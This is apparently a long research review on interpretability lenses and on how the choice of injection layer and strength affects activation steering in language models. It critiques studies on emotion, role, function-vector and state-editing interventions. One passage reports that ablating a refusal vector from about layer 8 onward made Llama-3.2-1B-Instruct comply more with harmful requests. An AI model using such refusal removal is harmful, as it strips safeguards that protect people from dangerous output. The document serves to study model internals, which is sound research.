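These early readouts don't seem to be spurious. In most of the models tested, removing the R-lens directions from the first half of the layers hurt accuracy on two-step questions more than removing the Jacobian lens directions did. However, the most striking examples involve facts about a single name or word, which a model may look up almost immediately. A judgement that depends on a whole passage could still form later. *U-Space* (2026), which reads a model's uncertainty from its internal states, found that switching to the R-lens brought no improvement in early layers.

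### When a decoder runs ahead of the model

A decoder can also make a concept appear too early. The tuned lens applies a linear map and a constant offset at each layer, both trained to reproduce the model's final prediction. Gurnee and colleagues compared it with two other lenses on a prompt whose answer, "red", depends on first identifying the planet Mars. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" at similar depths but produced fragments below 58% depth. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% depth onwards. Someone using only the tuned lens could conclude that the model had its answer before it had identified the planet.

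*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, explains the difference between a trained map and the Jacobian lens. A trained map learns what usually follows from a state. If states containing "Mars" often lead to "red", the map can predict "red" from such a state even though later layers still have to work out the colour. The Jacobian lens measures the effect of very slightly strengthening "Mars" across many ordinary prompts. Few of those prompts call for a planet's colour, so the main effect is to make the word "Mars" more likely.

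The tuned lens is even less informative in the earliest layers, where Gurnee and colleagues found that nearly all of its difference from the logit lens came from an offset that is the same for every input. It predicted the model's output better than the other lenses at every depth, but it was trained to do that. Researchers who want to know when the model computes something need a decoder that is worse at predicting the output.

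Different decoders can give conflicting results about whether a concept is present. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude some JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python. "Python" rose sharply in the Jacobian lens readout. They also built a linear probe from real examples of Python and other code, and removed the part of it that overlapped with the lens directions. The instruction barely changed this probe's reading, whereas real Python code changed it a lot. The reverse happened with verb tense. A sentence in the past tense raised the tense probe's reading by six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking.

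So the depth at which "Python" becomes readable depends on whether the decoder detects the idea of Python or features of actual Python code. An injection could add just one of these, and only the matching decoder would detect it.

### Mixing two countries

Gurnee and colleagues also ran an experiment that locates the start of the middle band without using the lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two countries. A model turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, before the first layer. Instead of the embedding of one country, they inserted

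(1 − α)·e_B + α·e_A

where e_A and e_B are the embeddings of the two countries. Suppose A is Japan and B is France. At α = 0 the model receives "France", at α = 1 it receives "Japan", and in between it receives a mixture that no real text would produce. They used 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences, raised α from 0 to 1 in each, and recorded the state at the blended word at every layer.

At each layer, they then measured how far the state h had moved from the pure France state h_B towards the pure Japan state h_A:

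share = (h − h_B)·(h_A − h_B) / |h_A − h_B|²

The share is 0 for pure France and 1 for pure Japan by construction, so only the values in between are informative. In the early layers, it rose smoothly with α, and a blend with 30% Japan gave a state roughly 30% of the way to Japan. From about 38% depth, the share stayed close to 0 until α reached a threshold, then jumped close to 1, so the state now represented one country rather than a mixture.

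The researchers measured the width of the change as the increase in α needed to take the share from 10% to 90%. This width would be 0.8 if the state followed the mixture exactly. It fell steeply across the layers between about 21% and 42% depth. The part of the state along the two countries' lens directions sharpened slightly earlier than the rest.

An average share of 0.5 at the threshold could mean that every state was halfway between the countries, or that half the states were France and half were Japan. To find out which, the researchers looked at individual trials at the most ambiguous value of α. In early layers, most shares were near 0.5. By about halfway through the model, the part of the state that the lens can read had split into two groups, near 0 and near 1. The rest still had many values in the middle and split only deeper in the model, so for the hardest inputs, some of the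 state was still unsettled well after 38% depth.

This suggests there is a window, before the model settles, in which a small injection can change its interpretation. Suppose the threshold is α = 0.5 and the blend is 45% Japan and 55% France. In an early layer, Japan's share is about 0.45, and an injection that adds 0.1 raises it past the threshold. If later layers treat the result like an ordinary blend, the model will settle on Japan. Once the model has settled on France, Japan's share might be 0.05, and the same injection would raise it only to 0.15, which is still much closer to France.

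The researchers changed only the input, so the experiment doesn't test that second injection. Later layers might pull a share of 0.15 back to 0, as the activation plateaus described earlier absorb small changes, or they might pass it on. A larger injection could cover the whole distance from France to Japan. That distance, |h_A − h_B|, is the natural-scale norm for this change of concept, so the result gives no reason to expect a natural-scale injection to fail after 38%. Swaps within the middle band change many of the model's answers, so a concept that has settled can still be replaced.

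The case is also narrow, because each blend concerned the identity of one word, and the model had to choose between two countries that could not both be right. A person's mood can be mixed, and the model may have to infer it from several sentences, so its interpretation of the mood may not settle at a single depth.

### Gradual, sudden and repeated formation

A sharp response to α at one layer is different from a sudden change between layers. Rahbar (2026) looked for sudden changes between layers in *The Ignition Index*. He trained linear probes for grammatical and semantic properties at every layer of 11 models, then fitted an S-shaped curve to their accuracy over depth. The average steepness was 113.1 with real labels and 11.8 with shuffled ones. This difference shows that the probes detected real structure, but it is a poor guide to how quickly concepts form. By the paper's formula, a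 curve's width in layers is about 4.39 divided by its steepness, so both averages correspond to less than half a layer, which is too narrow to measure with one probe per layer. Steepness also did not increase consistently with model size or input clarity.

In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026) tracked seven concepts, including sentiment, negation and certainty, through 35 models. At each layer he measured how well the residual stream separated contrasting texts, such as positive and negative ones. The separation often rose and fell more than once across the layers. Many researchers choose the layer with the highest peak, which ignores the other peaks. For joy, an early peak might reflect cheerful vocabulary and a later one the mood of the passage, although Henry's curves alone can't establish that. In related work, he found that the direction separating the two sets of texts keeps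 rotating while a concept forms, which is another reason not to use one layer's vector at a different layer.

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, place a boundary much later than 38%. They studied three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using questions such as what month comes four months after May. They did have to inject vectors to find the boundary. They injected one kind at the starting month to change that month, and another at the final token of the prompt to change the predicted month. The first kind had more effect in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and the second in the last third.

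They then measured the geometry of unedited states on Wikipedia text. As depth increased, states at the same closing token became closer together when the model's predictions were similar. In the late layers, the angle between two states reflected how similar the predictions were, while their lengths carried information about the context that did not determine the prediction. For these closing tokens, the relationship between geometry and prediction strengthened gradually, with no sudden change at two thirds of the model's depth.

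The two-thirds boundary also comes from comparing two token positions. A vector at the starting month loses its effect once attention has carried the month to the end of the prompt, even if the model is still working on the answer there. The boundary therefore marks when information has moved as well as when its use has changed. It doesn't contradict the 92% boundary in Claude, which is the depth at which the lens readout turns into the next token.

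### Why a readout cannot choose the layer

Henry's study tested whether readouts could show where to intervene. He had predicted that the best place would be the middle of the zone where a concept forms, but his removal experiments did not support this. In models that represent a concept redundantly, removing it had much the same effect at any layer, so the shape of the readout curve made little difference.

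A blank readout at a layer also doesn't show what an injection there would do. If joy only becomes readable at 40% depth, a joy vector injected at 10% might disappear, or it might persist until it reaches the layers that use it. Readouts from the unedited model can't show which would happen, because that model never has a joy vector at 10%.

Suppose two models have the same readout curve for joy at the word "kettle", with a peak at 60% depth. In the first model, attention carries joy from that word to the answer at 70% depth. In the second, attention does this at 50%, and the joy still readable at "kettle" at 60% no longer affects the answer. Injecting joy at "kettle" at 60% can therefore change the answer in the first model but not in the second, and this difference can't be seen from the readout curves.

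## Injecting the same concept at every layer

A more direct way to find out which layers matter is to inject a concept at each one in turn and see how the output changes. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) did this with emotions in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*. They also tested the common rule of thumb of injecting at the layer where a probe detects the concept best. In the model they examined most closely, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the probe did best at the last layer, but a joy vector injected there had almost no effect.

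Wang and colleagues used three omni-modal models, in which text, audio and images all pass through one residual stream. They recorded activations for 375 samples, 25 for each of five emotions in each medium. At every layer, they subtracted the average for neutral samples from the average for joyful ones, removed the two directions along which the whole dataset varied most, and rescaled the result. In the main experiments, the injected vector had a relative norm of 0.12, which turns the state by at most about 7°; some others also used smaller norms. Random vectors of the same length served as controls. A separate classifier then estimated the probability that each reply expressed joy. The effect is the change in that probability, which measures behaviour but not interpretation.

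The full sweep tested injection at each of Qwen's 28 layers separately, with three emotions, two strengths, five random seeds and 20 prompts, for a total of 16,800 replies. The effect was near zero at layers 0–5 and 25–27. In between, it peaked at layer 18 for joy (+0.194), layer 17 for anger (+0.079) and layer 20 for sadness (+0.040). Only the joy result is convincing. When GPT-5.5 judged replies from a stronger injection at four layers, the rise was 0.246 for joy but only about 0.02 for anger and sadness.

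The relative norm was the same at every layer, so a smaller angle cannot explain the weak effects at late layers. But a 7° turn may still represent less joy at layer 27 than at layer 18, if a real joyful prompt turns the state further at layer 27. The injections may also have been too small at early layers, because both strengths in the sweep were low (0.08 and 0.12) and early injections may need to be larger to get past an activation plateau.

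### The 26-fold gap

Wang and colleagues' headline figure is that injecting at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together works about 26 times better than injecting at layer 27, where the probe does best. The four layers together raised the probability of joy by 0.549, and layer 27 raised it by 0.021. This compares four layers with one; layer 18 alone raised the probability by 0.152, about seven times the effect of layer 27.

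Even the sevenfold figure is uncertain, because with 30 prompts the 95% intervals for both layers include zero (−0.004 to +0.313 for layer 18, −0.078 to +0.128 for layer 27). A ratio means little when its denominator might be zero, so the difference of 0.13 is a better summary. The full sweep, with 100 replies per setting, gives firmer evidence that injecting at layer 18 works. The random controls also support this, since the joy vector's result exceeded its control's by 0.219 at layer 18 and by 0.002 at layer 27.

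Wang and colleagues argue that where the concept is injected matters more than how many layers receive it. Moving a single injection from layer 27 to layer 18 multiplies the effect by seven, whereas adding the other three layers multiplies it by less than four. In absolute terms, however, the extra layers add more (0.40) than the move does (0.13). The four-layer injection also injects far more joy in total, and no condition injected a comparable amount at layer 18 alone. I therefore think this experiment shows that depth matters in Qwen, but not how much.

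### Where the probe does best

Comparing layer numbers alone overstates how badly the rule of thumb fails. Wang and colleagues trained their probes on audio or images and tested them on text, so their accuracy curve measures how far an emotion's representation is shared between media. Someone choosing a layer for steering text would normally train the probe on text. The curve is also nearly flat at the top. The probe reached 95% of its best accuracy by layer 20, which was also where injection worked best when the three emotions were combined. A researcher who picked the earliest layer within 5% of the maximum accuracy would have picked that layer.

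Before running the comparison, the researchers decided that reading and steering would count as mismatched if their correlation across layers was below 0.30 or their peaks were at least five layers apart. In all three models, the peaks were at least five layers apart, but the correlation was not below 0.30.

| Model | Layers | Best for the probe | Best for injection | Correlation | Joy effect, four layers |
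|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 (100%) | 20 (74%) | 0.45 | +0.549 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (81%) | 15 (48%) | 0.55 | +0.415 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (29%) | 19 (54%) | 0.36 | +0.022 |

Across the three models, the best layer for the probe ranges from 29% to 100% depth, while the best layer for injection ranges only from 48% to 74%. The paper calls this narrower band an architectural invariant, but three models are weak evidence for that. Three layers chosen at random would fall within 26 percentage points of each other about one time in six. MiniCPM also hardly responded to joy when the researchers injected it at layers 14, 18, 22 and 27, so its peak at layer 19 may be noise. If so, the only remaining evidence comes from Qwen and Phi-4, which are at opposite ends of the band.

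To explain the pattern, Wang and colleagues propose that steering needs a readable concept and enough remaining layers to act on it:

effect at layer L ∝ max(0, probe accuracy − θ) × max(0, layers remaining − τ)

The researchers fitted the thresholds θ and τ separately for each model. The formula gave the right peak for Qwen and missed Phi-4's by one layer, but two adjustable numbers make it easy to match one peak. For MiniCPM it predicted layer 10 instead of 19. No choice of thresholds could fix this, because between layers 10 and 19 the probe gets worse and fewer layers remain, so neither factor can increase. The formula can never place the best injection layer after the best probe layer. They suggest that each model may also have a minimum depth at which steering starts to work.

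They also argue that the injection at layer 27 failed because by then it is too late to change the model's words. In the logit lens, the word for the target emotion ranked around ten-thousandth until layer 22, then jumped into the top two at layer 23. But an injection after the last layer still shifts every token's score, as the earlier algebra showed. A simpler explanation is that this vector, at this strength, did not raise the scores of joyful words enough. The vector came from averaging the model's states over all the tokens in each sample, and at the last layer those states mostly encode the next token.

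Wang and colleagues took both the probe and logit lens results from unedited activations, and they never report a readout taken after an injection. Their experiment compares where joy is readable in the normal model with where adding joy changes the text. It therefore does not show that a late injection changes the readout without changing behaviour.

### When the logit lens finds the right layer

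Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found a readout that does predict where steering works. Billa used prompts with a single correct next word, such as "Thursday" after "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,", and measured how often the logit lens ranked that word first at each layer of Gemma-2-2B. To make a steering vector, Billa took the model's average state on prompts with one particular answer, such as "November", and subtracted its average state on the other prompts. Billa then added the vector to the model's state on those other prompts and measured how much the probability of "November" changed.

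The logit lens was never right in layers 0–15 of 26, and its accuracy rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. The effect of steering followed a similar pattern, with a rank correlation with lens accuracy of 0.72 to 0.87 across five types of task. Some correlation was expected, since both tend to increase with depth. With depth held constant, the pooled correlation was 0.51, and the correlation for geography questions was 0.37, which was not statistically significant. Always injecting at the next-to-last layer would have worked almost as well as using the lens to choose the layer, achieving at least 92% of the best possible effect on four of the five tasks and 79% on geography.

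A trained probe was a much less reliable guide to where to inject. It was more than 93% accurate at every layer, but injecting at the layer where it was most accurate raised the probability of "November" by only 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. On arithmetic, injecting at the probe's most accurate layer worked well (0.113 out of a possible 0.130).

The two decoders can disagree because a probe may use any difference between the two groups of prompts. Prompts with the answer "November" will often contain "October", and a probe could detect that word at layer 0, long before the model has computed the answer. The logit lens succeeds only when the state already points towards "November" in the vocabulary matrix. A vector injected late acts through the same matrix, so the lens tests something close to what the injection requires. For example, the logit lens had moderate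 accuracy on Billa's task with odd and even numbers, but steering failed. When Billa multiplied the steering vector by the vocabulary matrix, the target word ranked below 13,000th.

The probe's accuracy may also be less impressive than it sounds. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the answer "November". If the probe's task was to separate these from the rest, a probe that always answered "no" would have been right 98% of the time.

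Billa argues that the middle layers contain the answers, but in a nonlinear form that a simple vector cannot use. The evidence comes from a small neural network trained to correct the state before the vocabulary matrix is applied. This network found most answers by layer 15. But on geography it reached 100% accuracy, while Gemma answered only 60% of the questions correctly. The network must have learned some of the answers during its own training, so its success is poor evidence that Gemma had found them by layer 15.

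A natural-scale injection adds little at a layer where the answer has not formed yet. Billa injected the raw difference between averages, so this choice of scale could produce part of the late peak. In one demonstration, a vector meant to replace London with Paris made Gemma place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris" when injected at layer 22, but changed nothing at layer 13. A longer vector at layer 13 might have done more. The layers below the peak were sensitive to injection. On arithmetic prompts, a random vector of a given length changed the token scores about two and a half times as much at layer 18, where the lens was still never right, as at layer 24.

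The same convention affects comparisons between concepts. Over 24 pairs of contrasting words, a concept's highest logit lens accuracy correlated with its largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. But the vector for Europe versus Asia had a length of 112.5 and the one for natural versus artificial a length of 2.4, so the second concept may have failed partly because its vector was 47 times shorter. Among concepts on which the lens was right more than 10% of the time, the correlation was at least 0.84 in three models but about 0.5 in the other two.

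Following Billa's rule in Qwen2.5-Omni would have meant injecting too late, because the logit lens picked up emotion words only from layer 23, just after the band where injection worked best. The results may differ because the two studies measured success differently. A vector injected late can directly raise the score of one word, such as "November", whereas a joyful reply of up to 80 tokens needs more than one cheerful word. Billa's test on refusals fits this explanation. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, removing a refusal vector at layers from about 8 of 16 onwards made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, and the full replies changed too. But the injections also differed in size, so comparing the two studies doesn't show which difference matters.

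### How strength can change the ranking of layers

A sweep at one strength can also rank the layers differently from a sweep at another. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive the reason in their simplified model, which has no layers. They give each token z a log-odds M(z), which is its average log-probability after texts that express the concept minus its average after comparison texts. If the model has learned its training data perfectly, steering at strength α changes the token's probability from p(z) to

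p(z)·exp(αM(z)) / sum over all tokens of p(t)·exp(αM(t))

Their main theorem, the rise and fall of most tokens' probabilities described earlier, follows from this expression. Suppose the next word is "joyful" with probability 1%, "pleasant" with probability 4% and something unrelated otherwise, with log-odds of 2, 1 and 0. As α increases from 0 to 4 in steps of 1, the probability of "pleasant" goes from 4% to 10%, 16%, 14% and 7%. The combined probability of the two words follows an S-shaped curve, from 5% to 16%, 47%, 84% and 97%. A researcher who tracked only "pleasant" could conclude that the strongest injection hardly worked.

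If two layers peak at different strengths, the one that does better at low strength may do worse at high strength. In Wang and colleagues' sweep, the combined peak moved from layer 18 to layer 20 when the relative norm rose from 0.08 to 0.12. That shift is small enough to be noise, but it shows why each layer needs to be tested at more than one strength.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that in real transformers, as α grows, the token scores approach the ones the logit lens would give for the injected vector alone. Each layer reads a normalised copy of the stream, so the layers above the injection can add only a limited amount, however long the vector is, and a long enough vector outweighs everything else in the stream. In this limit, the prompt and the remaining layers no longer affect the scores, and injecting at layer 2 has the same effect as injecting after the last layer.

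In their layer comparison, they injected concepts at early, middle and final layers and looked at the most likely tokens at α = 200, which is 200 times the natural difference. For middle and final layers, the top tokens were mostly related to the concept, such as "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy. For early layers, they were often unrelated. At such a high strength, this may only confirm that the logit lens works poorly on early vectors. It is weak evidence about whether the model can use an early joy vector at a moderate strength.

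Their tests on complete replies are more informative. For each strength, they generated 32 replies to each of 12 prompts and had another language model judge whether the concept was present. Injection at middle and late layers usually gave the predicted S-shaped curve, while early layers gave more erratic ones. The researchers used raw vectors and the same range of α at every layer, so the angle of the turn varied with depth. But the range was wide enough that a layer that only needed a stronger injection could still show an effect. The judge accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense, so a high score did not require a coherent joyful reply.

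### The same size rule, a different best layer

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, matched their injections by relative norm, as Wang and colleagues had done, but found a much earlier peak. They injected the concept of the user's role in a conversation. Developers often test AI agents on users simulated by language models, which tend to play them as politely and thoroughly as an assistant. To compute the role vector, they had each model reflect on the same conversations from the user's side and from the assistant's, then took the difference between the average activations.

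They injected this vector at each of layers 1–31 in Qwen 3.5 9B while it wrote a request to an assistant. A judge model scored the requests from 1 to 5 for how short and informal they were and how little information they gave at once. Without steering, the average score was 1.51. Injecting the vector at layers 11–13 with a relative norm of 0.3 raised the average by about 2 points. From layer 19 onwards, injection had little or no effect on the score, and a stronger vector sometimes lowered it.

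Both studies matched sizes in the same way, so the matching method cannot explain why this peak comes at roughly 35–40% depth, but they used different concepts, models and measures of success. Token position may also matter. Jeong and colleagues injected at every position, including the prompt, and a vector added there needs later attention steps to carry it to the output. The best layers also varied between models. In Llama 3.1 8B they were mostly layers 1–10 of 32, well before the band that Wang and colleagues propose, and in Granite 3.3 8B they were around layer 12 and again at layers 19–23.

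The narrow peak in Qwen 3.5 depends partly on the injection strength tested. At a relative norm of 0.3, layer 11 scored 3.39 and layer 14 scored only 2.70. At 0.4, layer 14 scored 3.42, so it could produce the same change in style but needed a stronger injection.

Layer 14 also reached a matching score with less copying. When Jeong and colleagues increased the strength at layer 11 from 0.1 to 0.3, the share of each request that repeated wording from the task description rose from about 30% to 63%. At layer 14, the request with the matching score repeated only about 47%. A request that bluntly repeats the task is short and therefore scores well. Layer 14 would look like the better choice if the two layers were compared at strengths with equal effects on the score, rather than at equal relative norms.

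### Early reframing and late breakdown

Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, injected a vector for how demanding a question is. They ranked questions by Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scale with six levels, from remembering a fact to creating something new. The vector was the average activation on "create" questions minus the average on questions at a lower level. They injected it at layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 of one model, and the level their probe predicted from the steered activations rose by 1 to 1.5 on average.

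The effect on the text depended on the layer. Without steering, the model continued a prompt by asking about the differences between a histogram and a bar graph. After injection at layer 5, it asked about the key features of the graph and how to interpret its data. Raimondi and Gabbrielli suggest that the early injection may have changed how the model represented the task. Injection at layer 20 with the same α produced "Also also the graph graph interpretation interpretation", although the probe still detected a higher level.

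These are individual examples, and the researchers had no score for the level of the generated text. The contrast at layer 5 is slight, since both continuations are questions about graphs. The breakdown at layer 20 could also come from the size of the injection. The researchers multiplied the raw difference by the same α at every layer, and in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the distance between the averages for neighbouring levels grew steadily with depth. The injected vector was therefore probably longer at layer 20, though how far it turned the residual stream also depends on how much the stream had lengthened by then. A high α produced repetitive text in other examples too, so a smaller α might have kept the layer-20 output readable.

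The probe was trained to separate the same levels that defined the vector, so its higher reading is only weak evidence that the model was reasoning at a higher level. Injecting the vector at layer 20 changed both the probe's reading and the model's behaviour, but only the reading changed as intended.

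## Does later computation use the injected concept, or is the answer merely pushed?

Most layer sweeps measure only the reply, so they don't show whether the injected concept changed the model's interpretation or just pushed it towards particular words. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) introduces a task in which the two possibilities lead to different answers.

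### Editing a running calculation

The model starts from a given state, reads a list of moves and writes down the new state after each one. Each of the eight states combines one of four regions with a hidden bit. The region depends only on which moves have occurred, but the hidden bit also depends on their order.

One version of the task uses the quaternions, a number system in which the order of multiplication matters (i·j = k, but j·i = −k). The states are ±1, ±i, ±j and ±k, and the hidden bit is the sign. Each move multiplies the current state on the left by i, −i, j or −j. The model's input uses arbitrary letters in place of these symbols.

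Suppose the model has just written −k. The researchers change its internal state at the token for the sign, so that it represents a plus, and leave the text alone. What should come next depends on the move:

| Next move | Result from −k, as written | Result from k, as edited |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by i | j | −j |
| Multiply by −i | −j | j |

If the model uses the edited sign, the same edit must change the answer from plus to minus after one move and from minus to plus after the other. A vector that only made "minus" more likely would produce only the first change.

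Shih and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write these traces and made the edit at layer 12 of 28. They took the difference between the average activations for the two signs, kept the part that lay in a 16-dimensional subspace, and added that part to the residual stream. The edit is therefore no larger than the difference between the averages.

The next hidden bit matched the edited state in 80% of the quaternion cases and 91% of those in a second version based on the symmetries of a square. Edits of the same rank in random directions produced a match in about 2% of cases. This is far below the 50% expected from guessing because the model continues from the state in the text when an edit has no effect.

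In the move-swap test, the researchers kept the edited state fixed and compared the model's prediction with the correct result for the actual move and for a move that would give the opposite bit. The prediction matched the result for the actual move more often, by 57 percentage points in the quaternion version and 68 in the other. The difference would be zero if the edit pushed the model towards one answer regardless of the move.

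Another possible explanation is that an activation already contains the next answer as well as the current state, since the model reads the whole list of moves before it starts the trace. To check this, Shih and colleagues inserted an activation from a real run that was in the desired state but whose next move led to the opposite bit. The model followed the move in its own prompt 80% of the time and the other run's continuation 20% (90% and 10% in the second version). The main results also held in Mistral-7B, where agreement with the edited state was 93% and 94%.

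These tests are good evidence that the edit changed the model's interpretation, and they suggest where such an edit would stop working. In the quaternion version, one attention connection in layer 22 carries the sign from the edited token to the position where the model predicts the next token, and blocking that connection removed 94% of the effect. Editing the same token above layer 22 should do almost nothing, even though a probe would still detect the new sign there. The researchers did not test this, because they edited only layer 12 and a neighbouring layer.

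*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) found a cut-off of this kind in a model reading stories about what one character can see another doing. Patching the sentence with this information changed the model's answer only between layers 10 and 23. Patching the later tokens, where the model used the information, worked only after layer 31. Between those ranges, the answer changed only when both places were patched together. A layer sweep at one token position could therefore make some layers look inactive even though the model is still using the concept.

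Editing the sign at layer 12 worked in the state-tracking task because training had taught the later layers a rule for using it. A probe could decode the sign equally well in the original Qwen model and in a version trained only on final answers, because the token itself contains it. In those two models, agreement with the edited state stayed at chance after the edit. This comparison is weak, though, because neither model had properly learned to compute the next state.

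### Function vectors and the natural scale

Few concepts have an update rule as exact as multiplication, so the same test is harder to run on ordinary steering vectors. Shih and colleagues turned to function vectors, which represent tasks. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced these vectors in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. To make each vector, they gave a model prompts containing examples of a task, found the few attention heads that mattered most for performing it, and added up those heads' average outputs.

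Todd and colleagues added a vector for antonyms to GPT-J at layer 9 of 28. On prompts such as 'The word "x", means', the share of answers that gave the antonym rose from 1.5% to 55%. The right antonym differs from word to word, so the vector can't just be promoting the same tokens every time. The effect fell sharply when they added the vector at late layers, which they took as a sign that it triggers nonlinear computation in the layers that follow.

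Shih and colleagues tested a stronger claim, that a function vector recreates the state the model would have reached by doing the task normally. They added the vector at layer 7 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B for present-to-past conversion, and at layer 8 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B for English-to-Spanish translation. Each prompt had ten examples. In the misleading version, they shuffled the answers, so "dog" might go with "gato" and "cat" with "perro".

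They then intervened on the misleading prompt and measured how much the log-probability of the right answer rose relative to that of a wrong one. As a reference, they replaced the final token's state with the one from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every later layer. Replacing the state at the last layer almost guarantees the correct prompt's prediction, so the reference is best understood as the benefit of having correct examples.

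| Intervention on the misleading prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correct state at the chosen layer and all later ones | 100% | 100% |
| Function vector, full length | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector, natural scale | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Correct state at the chosen layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector for another task, same full length | 67% | −3% |
| Random vector, same full length | 18% | −32% |

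At full length, the function vectors were 77 times (Qwen) and 26 times (Llama) as long as the typical natural change at those layers. When shortened to that length, they had almost no effect. Inserting the correct state itself at that one layer also had almost no effect. A successful function vector therefore doesn't restore a state that the model would normally have at that point.

This is less surprising given that the vectors come from attention heads in layers 16–18 in Qwen and layer 13 in Llama, well above the layers where the researchers added them. At layer 7 or 8, the model has probably not yet brought much information about the task to the final token, so there is little for a natural-scale injection to reproduce. The state edit worked at natural scale, but at a token where the model already represented the sign. Injecting the function vectors just above the heads they come from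 would be a fairer test of whether natural-scale steering can work.

The equal-length controls are stronger evidence against the idea that the vector supplies the task to the model, at least in Qwen, where the vector for a different task worked at least as well as the right one. One possible explanation is that any large, structured change weakens the influence of the misleading examples. In Llama, only the right vector had a clear positive effect.

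Adding the same vectors after the last layer had almost no effect in either model (−3% and 6%), so the vectors don't act directly through the vocabulary matrix, and later layers have to transform them first. Shih and colleagues treat this set of controls as inconclusive because another condition in the set narrowly missed a numerical tolerance.

### Adding the vector and taking it away

Shih and colleagues tested how long an early injection has to remain in the residual stream by adding a function vector at its usual layer and subtracting the same vector at a later one. The subtraction leaves in place everything that the layers in between wrote in response to the vector. If those layers had already turned it into a separate representation of the task, steering would still work after the subtraction.

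They tried this with seven vectors in each model, across four tasks. In all fourteen cases, subtracting the vector removed the task-specific effect unless the subtraction came late. The earliest layer at which much of the effect survived subtraction ranged from 22 to 24 in Qwen and from 18 to 25 in Llama. If the vectors were added at layers 7 and 8, as in the main test, they had to persist for 10 to 17 layers. By that depth, adding and subtracting comparison vectors also changed the answers, so even the surviving effect may not come from a representation of the task.

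This is useful evidence about persistence, but it doesn't show whether later layers use the concept or the injection merely pushes the answer. The state edit would probably fail the same test. In the quaternion version, later layers clearly use the sign, but it has to stay at its token from layer 12 until attention reads it in layer 22, so subtracting the edit at layer 15 should cancel it.

Some injections disappear before they can affect the output. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered a model towards happiness at one layer, but the change disappeared within a few layers and didn't affect the model's behaviour. Steering over a range of layers made the change last until the output. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) found something similar in a model trained on the board game Othello. When the researchers changed the colour of one disc in the model's representation of the board, the next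 layer changed it back. They repeated the edit at later layers until the model stopped reversing it.

### How an early injection can be a push

The layers above an early injection may just turn the injected vector towards the output instead of using the concept. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* by training a separate vector for each layer to make a model perform a task without examples, such as labelling film reviews "positive" or "negative".

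In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, a vector trained for layer 24 immediately moved the state towards the two labels. One trained for layer 8 took several layers to have the same effect, and the vocabulary matrix decoded it into unrelated tokens. Yang and colleagues fitted a single matrix to describe how the later layers changed each vector. They constructed a replacement vector from only this matrix and the directions for "positive" and "negative", and it worked about as well as the original at most layers. The later layers changed the early vectors mainly by rotating them towards the labels.

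A vector trained on one task also transferred to another only if both used the same labels. The vector for a true-or-false inference task reached 46% accuracy on a second task with those labels, but no more than 1.3% on five others. This suggests that much of what the vector supplied was the set of permitted answers. The model still had to read the review to choose between "positive" and "negative", so the vector wasn't pushing it towards one fixed answer. But the vector didn't need to contain anything about how to judge a review.

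These results also weaken the 2023 argument based on the drop in performance at late layers. Yang and colleagues' vectors still worked to some extent there, while the older kinds of task vector failed, so part of the drop comes from using a vector that points the wrong way for a late layer.

Injecting early is not enough to change a model's interpretation. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) found function vectors most effective at layers 2–8, about twenty layers before the logit lens could read the answers. The later layers could be using the vector to work out the answer or gradually turning it towards the right words, and the gap is compatible with both.

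### A late repair that changed only the label

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) examined a late injection that seemed to fix a model's logical errors. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small 16-layer model, had to decide whether a second statement followed from a first or contradicted it. Without the injection, it almost always answered "entailment", meaning that the second statement followed. For example, it accepted that if Alice is married to Bob then Alice is married to Alice, and it missed all 4,957 contradictions in one test set.

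The researchers built a steering vector by subtracting the model's average state at layer 13 when it failed from its average state there when it succeeded. They injected the vector while the model wrote its answer. When they did this only for the kinds of question the model got wrong, accuracy on those questions rose to 100%.

They then applied the vector to related questions that the model already answered well, such as whether "Alice is a friend of Bob" implies "Bob is a friend of Alice". They call this test cross-rule transfer. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model wrongly reported a contradiction in 298 of 500 questions. If the injection had taught the model to recognise contradictions, it should not have caused these errors.

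Biasing the label directly does similar damage. Yuan and Vlachos added a constant to the score for the "contradiction" label, without changing the internal state, and 5,196 correct answers became wrong. The test set had 11,427 entailments, so accuracy on them must have dropped to about 55%. The vector and the bias also had identical accuracy on three other reasoning benchmarks, but this is weak evidence that they work the same way, because the vector made the model answer "contradiction" every time and any method that did so would get the same score.

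The timing of the injection provides better evidence. The model wrote out its reasoning before giving a label. Injecting the vector only at the label token was enough for 100% recovery, while injecting it only during the reasoning recovered nothing. The vector changed the final choice without any sign that it had improved the reasoning.

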